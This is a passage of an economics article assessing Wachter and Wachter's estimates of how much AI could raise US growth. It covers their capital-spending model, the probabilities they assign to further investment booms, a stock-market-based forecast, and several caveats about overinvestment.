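They estimate that the five largest builders had about $620 billion of equipment and buildings in 2022, a quarter of which wears out each year. From 2024 to 2027 the five are on course to invest $2,452 billion. In the model, a firm whose technology becomes twice as productive wants twice as much capital, and then has to keep replacing it as it wears out. The rise in productivity that makes the spending just worthwhile is

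(2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7

So managers must believe that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. The model's AI sector starts at about 3 percent of the economy, and its growth by that factor raises total GDP by about 5 percent.

Everything above 5 percent comes from Wachter and Wachter's further assumption that another boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029 and, separately, a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2030. The yearly figures below spread each gain evenly over 2024 to 2030.

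| Further booms | Assumed probability | Extra GDP | Extra growth per year | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.6 points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 6.8 points | 39% |

With two further booms, most of the gain would come at the end of the period. If the gain took three years, growth would average about 17 percent a year, counting ordinary growth of 2 percent, and MacAskill would win his bet. But the companies' spending doesn't show that two further booms have a 25 percent chance. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent for each boom because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty and because forecasts from the AI industry vary widely. If each boom had a 10 percent chance, the chance of both would be 1 percent.

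The 5 percent figure is better founded, but it measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong, as telecoms companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The five firms may also be competing for a market that only one or two of them can win. If so, their combined spending exaggerates what any of them expects the technology to deliver overall. Wachter and Wachter partly answer this by repeating the calculation for each firm as though it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is still large, from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle. But if a third of the total spending turns out to be a mistake, the factor of 2.7 falls to 1.9 and the gain in GDP falls to about 3 percent. The higher spending estimates from October would raise the factor only to about 2.9.

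Executives who set this spending have reasons to set it too high. They are investing mostly other people's money, and missing the next great technology might look worse for them than overspending alongside all their rivals. But Wachter and Wachter note that cautious managers might invest too little, and that some AI executives publicly predict far more than the model does.

The paper's long-run forecast, growth of about 7 percent a year, is derived from stock market data. Shares in large American companies pay about 1 percent of their price in dividends each year. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year forever. The required return is an assumption that adds 5 percent for the risk of holding shares to the 2.7 percent return on safe bonds. If investors require only 3 percent for the risk, expected growth falls below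 5 percent. Companies also return a lot of money to shareholders by buying back their own shares, and counting that would lower expected growth further.

The part of the calculation based on actual spending can be tested soon. In the model, the AI sector's output rises from $870 billion a year before the boom to about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. The sector is defined broadly and includes much of the five firms' older business. If output rises that much and nothing more follows, AI will have added less than one percentage point a year to American growth.
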